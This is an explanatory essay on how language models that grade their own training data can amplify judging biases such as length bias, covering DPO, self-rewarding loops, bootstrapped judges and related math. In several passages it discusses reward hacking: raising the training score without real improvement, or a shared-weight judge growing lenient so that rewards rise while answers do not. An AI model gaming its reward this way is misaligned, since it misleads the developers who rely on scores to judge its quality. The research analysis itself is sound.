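# Self-Reinforcing Biases in Language Models That Judge and Train on Their Own Outputs

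## How a language model comes to grade its own training data

A large language model writes text by repeatedly assigning a probability to each possible next word fragment and drawing one according to those probabilities. Developers first train it to predict a large amount of existing text. A second stage, post-training, turns it into an assistant that follows instructions, and much of that stage consists of marking some of the model's answers as better than others. For years developers mostly paid people to do the marking. They now increasingly use a language model, and in some methods the model being trained writes several answers to a question, grades them, and learns from the grades.

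Developers use a language model to grade its own training data mostly because human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, and they go out of date quickly because the raters saw answers from older and weaker models. But systematic faults in the model's grading can carry over into training. If the grader favors long answers, for example, that bias enters the training data and then the next version of the model. If that version also grades the next round, the bias may grow. How much of this happens depends on the details of the training loop.

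### Judges, scores and preference pairs

The policy is the model being trained, in its role as the writer of answers. A judge is a language model trained or prompted to evaluate answers. A self-judge is a judge that is the same model as the policy, or an earlier or later version of it.

A language model can judge answers by scoring them one at a time or by comparing them in pairs. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) uses scores. The judge sees a question and one answer, and awards one point for each of five criteria: the answer is relevant, covers a substantial part of the question, is useful on the basic elements, is well organised and reads as an AI assistant's direct and comprehensive reply, and is expert and perfectly tailored. The judge writes a justification of up to 100 words and then the total. *Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues,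 2024) instead has the judge compare two answers to the same question, reason about them in writing and name the better one.

The two formats go wrong in different ways. A comparison has to put one answer first, so the order can affect the verdict, and four answers need six comparisons (twelve, if each pair appears in both orders) where scoring needs four calls. Scores have no order problem but they bunch. Yuan and colleagues noticed that many of their judge's scores came out as 4, and thinned out the most common score when they assembled judging examples for training. The wording of the prompt matters enormously too. With one and the same model, their additive prompt ordered 65.1% of answer pairs as human raters had, while an older five-point prompt that described the levels as multiple-choice categories managed 26.6%. (A figure below one half is possible presumably because equal scores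 count as misses.)

Either kind of verdict can yield a preference pair, meaning two answers to one prompt, with one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Researchers in this area usually train on such pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO).

The older recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback, took two steps. Developers fitted a separate reward model to people's choices, so that it gave every answer a number, and then adjusted the policy to earn high numbers without straying too far from its starting point. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate model. For any reward function one can write down the policy that does best under those terms. Turned around, the same equation expresses the reward of an answer through the policy's own probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term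 cancels when the two answers belong to the same prompt, and what remains is a loss, a quantity for training to make small:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log \rho(y_w) - \log \rho(y_l)]\big)\Big], \qquad \text{where } \rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The prompt is $x$, the chosen ("winning") answer is $y_w$, and the rejected ("losing") answer is $y_l$. The policy being trained is $\pi_\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the policy from before this training began. The ratio $\rho(y)$ therefore measures how much more probable an answer has become since the start. The formula takes the logarithm of that ratio for the chosen answer, subtracts the same quantity for the rejected answer, scales the difference by $\beta$, and applies the logistic function $\sigma$, which turns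 any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss is the negative logarithm of the result, averaged over all pairs. Minimizing it trains the policy to make the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one than it was at the start. A smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move further from the reference model.

At the start of training, both ratios are 1, so the difference is 0 and $\sigma$ gives 0.5. If training makes the chosen answer ten times more probable and the rejected one ten times less probable, then with $\beta$ at 0.1 (the value Yuan and colleagues used), the scaled difference is about 0.46 and $\sigma$ gives about 0.61.

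The formula pushes the policy toward whichever response the label marks as chosen, and it has no term for quality. Rafailov and colleagues also show that the push is strongest on pairs that the policy currently orders against the label. They designed this weighting with correct labels in mind, so that training concentrates on the policy's mistakes, but when a label is wrong, it pushes hardest on pairs that the policy had ordered correctly.

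### The self-rewarding loop

In the original DPO method, people provide the labels. In January 2024, Yuan and colleagues replaced most of these labels with the model's own scores, and their experiment is still the standard example of a model that supplies its own training signal.

They started from Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, and two small sets of human-derived data, both from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations in which people had ranked alternative replies. The first set held 3,200 highly ranked question-and-answer examples and taught the model to follow instructions. The second held 1,630 examples of judging. People had supplied only rankings, with no written justifications or scores, so the team had a model trained on the first set write the judgments, and kept those whose scores put the answers in the same order as the human raters.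 Ordinary supervised training on both sets gave a model called $M_1$, which could answer questions and grade answers. From there each round, meaning one cycle of generating, judging and training, ran as follows:

1. A fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, wrote new prompts in the manner of the human ones.
2. The current policy wrote four answers to each prompt, with some randomness so that they differed.
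3. The same model, now under the scoring prompt, graded every answer three times, and the team averaged the three scores because single scores varied.
4. The answer with the highest average became the chosen one and the answer with the lowest became the rejected one. If the two scores were equal, the pair dropped out.
5. DPO on these pairs produced the next model, which went back to step 2 both as the writer and as the judge.

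If four answers average 3.3, 4, 4 and 4.7, the loop trains the model to prefer the 4.7 answer to the 3.3 answer and ignores the other two. The first round produced 3,964 pairs and turned $M_1$ into $M_2$; the second produced 6,942 and turned $M_2$ into $M_3$. Yuan and colleagues count the training on human data as the first of three iterations, so only two involve self-judging. The loop was not fully closed, because an outside model, Anthropic's Claude 2, helped decide when to stop each training run by comparing successive checkpoints on 253 validation prompts. Training on only the high-scoring answers, without the rejected ones, did not help.

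Each round of training raised the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 prompts on which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The rate was 9.94% for $M_1$, 15.38% for $M_2$ and 20.44% for $M_3$. $M_3$ still lost to GPT-4 Turbo most of the time, but it scored higher than Claude 2 and an earlier version of GPT-4. Its training used a few thousand human examples, while that of Llama 2's chat version used over a million annotations. In direct comparisons, again judged by GPT-4, $M_2$ beat $M_1$ on 55.5% of test prompts and lost on 11.7%, and $M_3$ beat $M_2$ on 47.7% and lost on 12.5%. The answers also more than doubled in length over the same rounds, which Yuan and colleagues acknowledge may account for part of the improvement.

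The judge also improved, which was more surprising. On held-out Open Assistant data, the share of answer pairs that the model ranked in the same order as human raters rose from 78.7% to 80.4% to 81.7%, even though neither round contained new examples of judging. (The model without judging examples scored 65.1%, so most of the gain came from the human-ranked seed data, before the first round began.) Yuan and colleagues suppose that a model that gets better at following instructions in general also gets better at following the instruction to grade. That may be right, but the rise over two rounds is a modest three points, and two of the other four measures of agreement had stopped rising by $M_3$. The judge still disagrees with people on 18% of pairs, and the average doesn't show whether those disagreements are random or consistently lean one way, which makes a large difference here.

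Nearly all the evidence for better answers came from GPT-4, which is itself a language model with its own biases, so the team also ran a human check. They drew 50 instructions at random and compared each of the three models with the baseline trained on human answers alone. Three of the authors judged each pair without knowing which model had written which answer, and the majority decided. Later models beat the baseline by wider margins, in line with GPT-4's verdicts. This is some evidence of improvement, but the sample was small and the raters, though blinded, were not independent. Gains were also smaller on mathematics and reasoning than on writing and role-play, and scores on several standard knowledge and reasoning tests fell slightly between $M_1$ and $M_3$. Yuan and colleagues called the results preliminary, expected the improvement to level off, and left open whether the loop could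 lead to reward hacking, which means raising the score used as the training reward without improving what it is supposed to measure.

### Judges that learn from their own judgments

In the self-rewarding loop, the model's judging ability changes as a by-product. Wang and colleagues, also at Meta, trained that ability directly, with no policy in the loop. They aimed to produce a better judge without human preference labels. The result is a bootstrapped judge, one that learns from model-generated judgments or answer pairs.

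Checking a judgment without a human label requires a pair of answers whose correct order is known in advance. Wang and colleagues made such pairs from 20,582 reasoning questions that real users had put to chatbots. They had an open model, Mixtral, answer each question. Then they asked Mixtral to alter the question slightly, keeping the topic but asking for something else, and to write a good answer to the altered version. If the original asks for an explanation of how vaccines work that a child can follow, the altered version might ask for one for medical students. The second answer counts as the worse of the two because it answers the wrong question, even if it is fluent and accurate.

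Next the judge compared the pair 15 times, writing out its reasoning each time. Wang and colleagues picked one judgment at random from those that reached the right verdict and added it to the training set. If all 15 were wrong, they dropped the example. They shuffled the order of the two answers and balanced the training set between verdicts for A and verdicts for B, so that the judge could not learn to favour a position. Then they trained Llama-3-70B-Instruct to reproduce the selected judgments, including the reasoning, and used the improved judge to produce judgments for the next round. Every round started from the original Llama model, so only text written by the previous judge passed from one round to the next. After five rounds, accuracy on RewardBench, a test set for judges, had risen from 75.4% to 88.3%.

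A judge that gets a particular pair right only one time in five still has about a 96% chance of at least one right verdict in 15 tries, so the method can find rare good judgments and train the judge to produce them more often. Most of the pairs that the filter drops are ones the judge gets wrong nearly every time, so the training data doesn't cover its most persistent errors. The filter also checks only the final verdict, so it keeps judgments that reach the right answer through bad reasoning. Finally, the method assumes that the answer to the altered question is worse, and no person verifies this for each pair.

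### Three arrangements of judge and policy

How far a judging error can travel depends on what happens to the judge while the policy trains.

The judge may be frozen, meaning that developers train a reward model once and then leave it unchanged. This is the classic setup, and it remains common now that the reward model is often a generative reward model, a language model that reasons in writing before it gives a score. *Efficient Resource-Shiftable RL Post-training with Generative Rewards* (2026), which studies how to share hardware among the stages of such training, uses a typical setup in which a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model is the policy, a separate and larger Qwen3 model is the judge, and only the policy's weights change. Developers can measure a frozen judge's bias once, and the measurement stays valid for that judge. The policy can still drift further toward the bias each round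 because the judge rewards it. But since the judge is fixed, if answers get longer, the cause is a change in the policy.

In the second arrangement, the judge shares the policy's changing weights, as in the self-rewarding loop, so every update to the policy also changes the judge. The DPO loss does not control how the judge changes, because it is computed on the answers and does not measure whether later verdicts are accurate. The judge improved slightly in Yuan and colleagues' experiment, but the procedure does not guarantee improvement. A rising score is also harder to interpret, since both the policy and the judge have changed.

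The third arrangement trains the judge on its own judgments, as Wang and colleagues did. The verdicts are training targets, so training directly reinforces any error that passes the filter, which makes the filter very important. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) describes a stricter one. A model learns to write a passage and then a verdict on it, first by imitating a teacher judge and later by receiving a reward whenever its verdict matches the passage's true label. When a fixed rule produces the label, the judge's own opinion cannot affect it. Other variants rely more on the model's own judgment and have it grade its verdicts too, as a meta-judge.

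Current systems combine these arrangements. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek describes dropping conventional reward models for tasks that are hard to verify. Instead, the policy network itself acts as the generative reward model and scores answers against written criteria. Reinforcement learning trains it to judge as well as to write, using "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations". This combines the second and third arrangements in models of up to 1.6 trillion parameters. DeepSeek applies the method to specialist models, more than ten of which it later merges into the released model. It calls the resulting scores highly robust, but gives no figure for this in its description of the method.

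Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, has taken a similar approach. For open-ended writing, its Kimi K2 model used a "self-critique rubric reward", in which the model assessed its own answers against written criteria. *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes generative reward models that extend this method to coding agents, search agents and other tasks, with criteria such as helpfulness, level of detail and the visual quality of the output. Moonshot uses several alternative sets of criteria to limit reward hacking. Both companies use simple rules or tests for tasks where a program can check the outcome, and model judges for the rest. This is sensible engineering, but it means they rely on model judges where mistakes are hardest to notice.

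### The four biases

Some of a judge's mistakes are noise, as when it scores the same answer 3 on one try and 4 on the next. Noise does limited damage, and averaging three scores, as Yuan and colleagues did, removes part of it. A judging bias is a systematic error, and averaging doesn't remove it. If a judge overrates an answer for the same reason all three times, the average will also be too high. Amplification means that such a bias grows from round to round, in the policy's answers, the judge's verdicts, or both.

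Length bias is a judge's tendency to favor longer answers more than their quality warrants. Self-preference is its tendency to overrate its own answers or those of closely related models. Position bias is its tendency to prefer an answer because of its position in the prompt. A related problem for judges that give scores is that the scores can bunch together or drift upward. A blind spot is a class of wrong answers that the judge accepts as right, usually measured by the false-positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers the judge accepts.

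## Why a judging bias can grow from round to round

Suppose a judge's score for an answer is the sum of the answer's quality, an undeserved bonus for some trait such as length, and noise that changes with each reading. Averaging three scores of the same answer cuts the noise variance to a third but doesn't change the bonus.

The self-rewarding loop then keeps only the highest- and lowest-scoring of four answers, which selects for anything that raises a score. If quality, noise and the undeserved bonus are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 1, 1 and 0.5, and each answer is scored once, the chosen answer beats the rejected one by an average of 1.37 in quality and 0.34 in bonus. Averaging three scores per answer raises these margins to 1.64 and 0.41. The pairs are better but also carry more of the bias, and the ratio of quality to bonus stays at four to one. Drawing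 sixteen answers instead of four, still with three scores each, raises the margins to 2.81 and 0.70.

With real judges, the ratio can get worse as selection gets harsher. In *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), models compared their own answers in knockout tournaments, and each further round generally added less accuracy than the one before. The paper attributes this to the judge's errors, because the surviving answers are increasingly likely to have benefited from them. Voting doesn't help with such errors either. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) asks the judge the same yes-or-no question several times and drops answers on which the verdicts are too divided. On logic puzzles, a small model's verdicts became more accurate as the required agreement rose, but requiring more agreement can't filter out a mistake that the judge makes every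 time.

Training then combines the effects of many examples, which makes the difference between noise and bias very large. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) took a model's answers to mathematics problems, computed the update that correct labels would produce, and corrupted the labels in two ways. When they flipped 20% of the labels at random, the expected update had a cosine of 1.01 with the correct one (a cosine of 1 means the same direction, and the excess is sampling error). When they instead flipped 20% by a rule, marking the longest correct answers wrong and the shortest incorrect ones right, the cosine fell to 0.29. With 30% flipped by the same rule, it was −0.13, so training would have pushed the model slightly the wrong way.

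If each label flips independently with probability $\varepsilon$, the expected update is $(1-2\varepsilon)$ times the correct one. At a 20% flip rate, it is 40% smaller but points in the same direction. The remaining noise averages out as the batch grows because it differs from prompt to prompt. But errors that follow a common rule add up as fast as the correct signal does, so a larger batch doesn't remove them.

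The length rule is a deliberately harsh test. An ordinary learned reward model, whose preferences also recur on every prompt, reached 0.98 in the same comparison, so its bias turned the update by only about 11 degrees. A turn this small matters mainly if later updates keep turning in the same direction.

### A fixed judge adds and a self-judge multiplies

A simple formula approximates one round of training. Suppose the new policy maximizes its average reward minus $\beta$ times its divergence from the current policy, where the divergence (the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL) measures how far the answer probabilities have moved:

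$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t)$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the policy after $t$ rounds and $r(y)$ is the reward for answer $y$; the prompt is the same throughout, so the notation omits it. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing. This requires $r(y) - \beta\log[\pi_{t+1}(y)/\pi_t(y)]$ to have the same value for every answer, and solving for the new policy gives

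$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Now take two answers, A and B, and look at the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities:

$$\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(A)}{\pi_{t+1}(B)} = \log\frac{\pi_t(A)}{\pi_t(B)} + \frac{r(A)-r(B)}{\beta}$$

With a fixed judge, the last term is constant, so the log-odds grow by the same amount each round. If the reward is instead the current model's own log-probability, $r(y)=\log\pi_t(y)$, the last term is the current log-odds divided by $\beta$, and each round multiplies the log-odds by $1+1/\beta$. Equivalently, each round raises every probability to the power $1+1/\beta$ and rescales them to sum to 1.

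Let $\beta$ be 1 and let the model start with 60% on A and 40% on B, which is odds of 1.5. The self-judge squares the odds every round. For comparison, take a fixed judge that gives A the same advantage in the first round, so that it multiplies the odds by 1.5 every time. The probability of A then develops as follows:

| After round | Fixed judge | Self-judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 69% | 69% |
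| 2 | 77% | 84% |
| 3 | 84% | 96% |

The fixed judge in this example could be a frozen copy of the starting model. After three rounds, training with the fixed judge has raised the original probabilities to the fourth power, and training with the self-judge has raised them to the eighth.

The two columns agree after the first round, so one round isn't enough to distinguish drift toward a fixed judge from self-reinforcement. Yuan and colleagues ran only two rounds of self-judging, which is barely enough to see a difference even in the ideal case. With a fixed judge, the policy also keeps moving toward certainty, because developers measure divergence from the latest policy in each round. If they measured it from the original policy throughout, the policy in the left-hand column would stop at 69%.

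*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analyses repeated retraining on synthetic data filtered by a fixed verifier. It finds short-term gains, then convergence to what it calls the verifier's "knowledge center". The model ends up with any bias the verifier has, but no more of it than the verifier had.

The multiplying column is an idealization, because prompted judges don't output log-probabilities. A judge's score under Yuan and colleagues' prompt may have little to do with the probability the model assigns to the answer. The log-odds equation still holds for such a judge, with its score as the reward, but growth speeds up only if later versions of the judge give A a larger margin over B than earlier versions did. Experiments are needed to determine whether a model also gives higher prompted scores to text it finds familiar, which is important for understanding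 self-preference.

Shared weights can also corrupt a judge more directly when a single reinforcement-learning objective trains the model as both writer and judge, as in some methods. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) points out that the measured reward can then rise because the judge has become more lenient, even if the answers are no better. In its experiments, naive training of this kind lowered the model's score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, by roughly 19 points over 400 steps and left it well below the starting model's. The self-rewarding loop gives the model no such direct incentive to judge leniently, since the DPO loss depends only on the answers and a judge that gave every answer full marks would produce only ties, which the loop discards.

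### When the same arithmetic improves a model

The derivation holds whether or not A is right. If A is right, three rounds raise the model's accuracy from 60% to 96% without any outside information, which is roughly what advocates of self-improvement hope for.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, call the process sharpening. They argue that a model can improve by training on its own output, even though it gains no new information, because some of the knowledge it already has is hard to reach. A model can easily compute how probable a given answer is, but finding the most probable of all possible answers is intractable in the worst case. Sampling many answers and training on the one the model itself scores highest changes its weights so that it is more likely to produce high-scoring answers without that search.

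To test this, Huang and colleagues drew 50 answers per question from each of several models and kept the one with the highest log-probability. For every model, this improved on greedy decoding (always taking the most probable next fragment) on at least one task, and correct answers tended to have higher log-probabilities than incorrect ones. Training on the selected answers also raised accuracy. Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, gained 19% over greedy decoding on MATH, a set of competition problems, but only 2% on the easier GSM8K. These figures are favourable because the team trained only on combinations of model and task that had looked promising beforehand and reported the best checkpoint of each run.

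Selecting the answer with the highest log-probability sometimes made answers worse, for two reasons. A weak model's probabilities carried little information about correctness, and the score itself often favored short answers because a long answer multiplies more probabilities together. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 lost accuracy because the selected answers left out reasoning steps that it needed. This is the reverse of the usual bias toward long answers, and it comes from the score alone, without any influence from a prompt or human rater.

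Huang and colleagues also prove how many samples sharpening needs. The number grows with the average of $1/\pi(y^*)$, where $y^*$ is the model's most probable answer, because an answer that never appears in the samples can't be selected. Their guarantee for a DPO-like method also requires $y^*$ to be more probable than the second most probable answer by some margin. Both conditions concern the probabilities the model assigns to answers. It is a separate assumption that the most probable answer is also a good one, and their experiments support it for some models and tasks.

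Song and colleagues measure that missing part. Their generation-verification gap is the average quality of a model's answers after reweighting them by a judge's verdicts, minus the average quality before. Improvement needs answers that differ in quality, verdicts that carry information about the difference, and training that reproduces the reweighted answers faithfully. For a single prompt, the gap has a simple form:

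$$\text{gap} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,u)}{\mathbb{E}[w]}$$

Here $w$ is the weight the verdict gives an answer, $u$ is the answer's true quality, and the covariance is positive when better answers tend to get more weight. The same expression works for any other trait. With length in place of $u$, it gives the change in average length that the round selects for. A judge can therefore have a positive gap and a length bias at once, and training on its verdicts will then make the answers both better and longer.

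The measured gap varies widely between tasks. On small Sudoku puzzles, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 model solved 8.8%, and filtering its answers by its own verdicts added 17 percentage points, while the smaller Qwen2 models gained almost nothing. On factual trivia, the gap stayed below one point at every size, presumably because a model that can't produce the right answer can't recognise it either. The judge's bias can influence selection most in such cases, because verdicts that carry no information about quality still favour whatever else the judge responds to.

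Song and colleagues also repeated the process on GSM8K with four Qwen models. The gap fell nearly to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same speed in large and small models. Over the same rounds, the models became more likely to solve a problem in a few attempts but less likely to solve it in many, which means that rare correct answers were disappearing. Song and colleagues suggest that the models fail to recognise these answers and settle on wrong ones for some questions. This matches the prediction in the multiplying column for the case where B is the right answer.

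### A guarantee about confidence

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tries to explain theoretically why the loop that Yuan and colleagues introduced improves over several rounds without collapsing. The paper uses the current policy's own log-probability as the reward, so it analyses the self-judge in the table above, with limited data added.

They assume that the model class contains the ideal updated policy. They also assume that on every prompt and in every round the model gives its favourite answer a probability of at least $c$, and that this answer leads the runner-up by at least $\gamma$ in log-probability. Finally, $\beta$ has to be small, on the order of $1/\sqrt{n}$ with $n$ answer pairs per round. (One of their equations inverts $\beta$; the training loss uses it as here.) After $T$ rounds, the share of prompts on which the model still gives its own favourite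 answer a probability of $1-\delta$ or less is then, with high probability, at most on the order of

$$\frac{S + F_T}{\gamma\,\delta\, n^{1/2}}, \qquad \text{where } S = c^{-1/2} \text{ and } F_T = \kappa_0^{1/2}\,\big(1 + (nc)^{1/2}\big)^{-(T-1)/2}$$

The quantity $\kappa_0$ is the average of $1/p$, where $p$ is the probability the starting model gives its most likely answer, so it is large when that model is uncertain. The term containing it, $F_T$, shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, while $S$ stays the same. Fu and colleagues conclude that repeated rounds overcome a poor start, which a single round can't reliably do.

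This bound does not take into account which answer is correct. A model that gives a wrong answer 60% probability at the start and 96% at the end counts as a success, because it has become confident in the answer it already preferred. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds are "not aimed at fitting an external true preference", but the theorem does not support their description of the result as a safeguard against a flawed model amplifying its own biases. The exact version of the update raises all probabilities to the same power, which preserves their order, so the most probable answer at the start remains the most probable throughout.

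The claim about poor starts is also weaker than it looks. The definition of $c$ includes the starting model, so $\kappa_0$ can't exceed $1/c$, and the term that fades is never larger than the term that remains. Taken as written, the bound therefore improves by at most a factor of two, however many rounds follow the first. The proof also covers only log-probability rewards, while the loop it is meant to explain uses prompted scores. The result describes how confidence concentrates, which can happen whether the model improves or its errors become entrenched.

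### Errors on one question and errors across many

The arithmetic so far treats each question separately, and some experiments closely match it. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, with its own average log-probability as the reward. In 22 cases, training only made the model more confident in its initial answer, right or wrong. In the other three, the answer changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong. They also prove a similar result for majority voting, which rewards an answer for matching the model's most common answer. If the majority answer stays the same and each update strengthens it, the model converges on that answer.

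On a large training set, majority voting at first matched or beat training with true labels, but then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. He and colleagues varied the settings and the type of reward, and accuracy eventually declined in nearly every case; their most stable configuration lasted about 1,000 steps. How the answers got worse depended on the bias of each reward. A reward that multiplies probabilities favours brevity, and the answers got shorter. Rewards that average confidence over the text favour repeating predictable phrases, and the answers became repetitive. He and colleagues leave prompted self-rewarding out of their analysis, so their results are evidence about a related family of methods.

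One of their results doesn't fit the question-by-question account. After they trained the model on six problems for which the best-rewarded answer was mostly wrong, it correctly answered two other problems it had been getting wrong. Wilson and colleagues suggest this happens because all questions share the same weights. In the batches they measured, a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in its answer. Of 66 hard test problems on which the base model's majority answer was wrong, 13 had a correct majority after 20 steps of majority-vote training, about three times what resampling alone would produce. Their explanation is that the wrong labels had little in common, so their effects mostly cancelled, while the effects of the correct labels reinforced one another.

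This is encouraging for self-training, but the runs were short and used one model. Training on true labels also did much better, raising the accuracy of the majority answer on MATH-500 from 75% to 85%, while training on votes raised it to 77%. Over the nine steps that Wilson et al. tracked, the voting errors built up slightly faster than they would in a random walk. He et al. saw collapse much later in training, so both findings can be right. A mistake peculiar to one question will probably cancel out, at least for a while. But every answer has a length, a position and a style, so a bias toward a certain length, a certain position or a familiar style pushes in the same direction throughout the batch.

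### What self-reinforcement requires

A judging bias reinforces itself in the strict sense only if all of the following hold:

1. The judge makes the same kind of error on many different prompts.
2. The policy's answers to a prompt differ in the trait that the judge overrates. If all four are equally long, length can't decide between them.
3. Training on the chosen answers makes the trait more common in new answers.
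4. The same training also widens the judge's undeserved margin for the trait.
5. No correction from outside the loop is strong enough to offset this widening.

A frozen judge can meet the first three conditions but not the fourth. To test a self-judge for the fourth, one can give its successive versions the same answers, matched for quality, and measure whether the margin in favor of longer ones grows. Finding that answers get longer after each round is not enough, because training with a judge whose preference for length stayed constant would also lengthen them.

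Some growth in a trait may come simply from retraining on model output, even if the judge's verdicts are fair, so the comparison also needs a control without any judge. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) describes self-training as a chain of learners, each learning from the previous one's output. It draws on a proof by Ren and colleagues that such a chain steadily amplifies the learners' prior biases, provided that learning from examples in a prompt approximates Bayesian inference.

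The last condition depends on the starting point as well as the strength of the correction. Suppose half of the reward is the model's own log-probability, and the other half is an outside signal that favours the right answer over the wrong one by 1. If $\ell$ is the current log-odds of the right answer, each round changes it by $(\ell+1)/2\beta$. This change is positive when $\ell$ is above −1, which means the model gives the wrong answer less than about 73% of the time. Above 73%, the wrong answer gains ground in every round, even though the outside signal favours the right one.

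## Longer answers and length control

A self-judging loop easily amplifies length, because a policy's answers to the same prompt usually vary in length and judges tend to score longer ones higher. Among four answers of similar quality, the judge often picks the longest. Training on these choices makes the policy's answers longer on average in the next round, and the judge again picks the longest. The loop has no built-in limit on this growth except the maximum length that developers set.

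The average length of answers from Yuan and colleagues' models on AlpacaEval rose from 1,092 to 1,552 and then to 2,552 (presumably in characters, the benchmark's usual unit), and they acknowledge that length may have contributed to their gains. Answers grew by 42% in the first self-judged round and 64% in the second. Growth would be expected to accelerate if the judge's own bias were increasing, but this is weak evidence that it was. The second round also used 75% more preference pairs, so the policy may simply have moved further. More importantly, the researchers measured the judge's agreement with human rankings but not its length bias, and they never had the three models score a common set of answers matched for quality. It would also help to repeat the rounds with a frozen copy of the first model as judge, because any growth in that run would have to come from the policy.

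The training loss may also contribute to longer answers. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, ran DPO on human preferences about dialogues and summaries, with no model judge and no repeated rounds. The chosen answers were only slightly longer than the rejected ones: 79.6 against 75.7 tokens (word fragments) for dialogues, and 37.9 against 35.2 for summaries. But the trained models wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data.

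To see why, Park and colleagues looked at the reward implicit in a DPO policy, which is $\beta\log\rho(y)$ in the notation of the DPO loss. This reward had little or no correlation with length on the training answers, but length explained 30–46% of its variance on the policy's own new answers. Training had thus produced a preference for length that appeared mainly on answers outside the training data, such as those a loop generates for its next round.

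*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that the DPO loss is sensitive to length, and its corrected version of the loss produced answers 10–40% shorter. A plausible reason for the sensitivity is that an answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so a longer answer gives training more terms to change. A judge with a small, constant length bias might therefore be enough to produce the growth in answer length that Yuan and colleagues saw.

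### How much of the reward was length

Answers also got longer in the older recipe, where a frozen reward model trains the policy. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the gain in reward came from the added length. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three datasets: WebGPT (long answers to general questions, with human labels), Stack (technical questions, with upvotes as labels) and RLCD (dialogues with synthetic labels). Average length rose from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

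They then sorted the answers from before and after training into bins 20 tokens wide and compared rewards within each bin. If training only makes answers longer, the average reward rises but the rewards within each bin do not. Improvement within bins accounted for 2% of the total gain on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The figure for Stack may be higher partly because its starting model already wrote close to the length limit.

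In a second experiment, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for being close to a target length. The resulting policy beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 64% on RLCD and 59% on Stack. With the ordinary reward model, the figures were 58%, 63% and 58%. Language models simulated the human preferences in these comparisons, so the evaluation may also have had a length bias.

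But length doesn't fully explain the wins. Sampling eight answers from the starting model and keeping the longest gave a win rate of only 48% on WebGPT, although those answers were longer than the length-trained policy's (141 tokens versus 118). Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for moving away from the starting model rules out padding and repetition, so a policy rewarded only for length has to lengthen its answers with more description.

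The reward models were the main source of the problem. On WebGPT, the correlation between reward and length within a batch was 0.72. Balancing the training pairs by length lowered it to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy on held-out preferences also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Apparently, much of what the model had learned from this dataset was that people prefer longer answers. On RLCD, balancing hardly reduced the correlation.

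### Is a longer answer a better one?

People prefer longer answers too, so it is hard to call a judge's preference for them an error without a human comparison. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) collected human verdicts on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages and had twelve language models judge the same pairs in both orders. The models chose the longer answer in 64.9% of cases on average, and people chose it in 60.2%. Ten of the twelve models favored length more than people did.

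Judges favored longer answers more than people did by about five points on average, but the gap varied widely. For overall quality, it was −0.2 points when the answers' lengths were within 25% of each other and 9.1 points when one answer was at least twice as long as the other. It was larger for judgments of naturalness (6.5 points) than of relevance (1.4 points). It reached 7.5 to 8.9 points in English, Norwegian, Spanish and Urdu, while in Hindi the judges favored length slightly less than people did. Only one person annotated each pair, though a second reviewed the work, and the newest judges, such as GPT-5, date from 2025. For a self-judging loop, the result suggests that length bias has the most influence when a policy's answers to the same prompt vary widely in length.

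Some researchers argue that much of this preference is justified because longer answers contain more information, which users often want too. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) asked models for concise, ordinary and detailed answers. It estimated the amount of information in each answer, or its "information mass", from conditional entropy, which is roughly how unpredictable the text is given the question. Detailed answers won most often and concise ones least often. Singhal and colleagues also accept that optimizing for length may be legitimate.

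One way to test whether a judge favors length itself is to rewrite an answer in more words without adding information and see whether the verdict changes. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) describes this test but notes that rewriting can also change the style and fluency. Comparing different samples from the same model avoids rewriting, but the samples may differ in quality.

More information isn't always an improvement either. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) studied judges that compare two answers about an image. The more informative answer was misleading in 32% of the original test pairs, and the judges reached over 65% accuracy. When the researchers raised the share of misleading pairs to 50%, accuracy fell to slightly above chance. The judges had relied on how informative an answer was, which worked only while informative answers were usually right.

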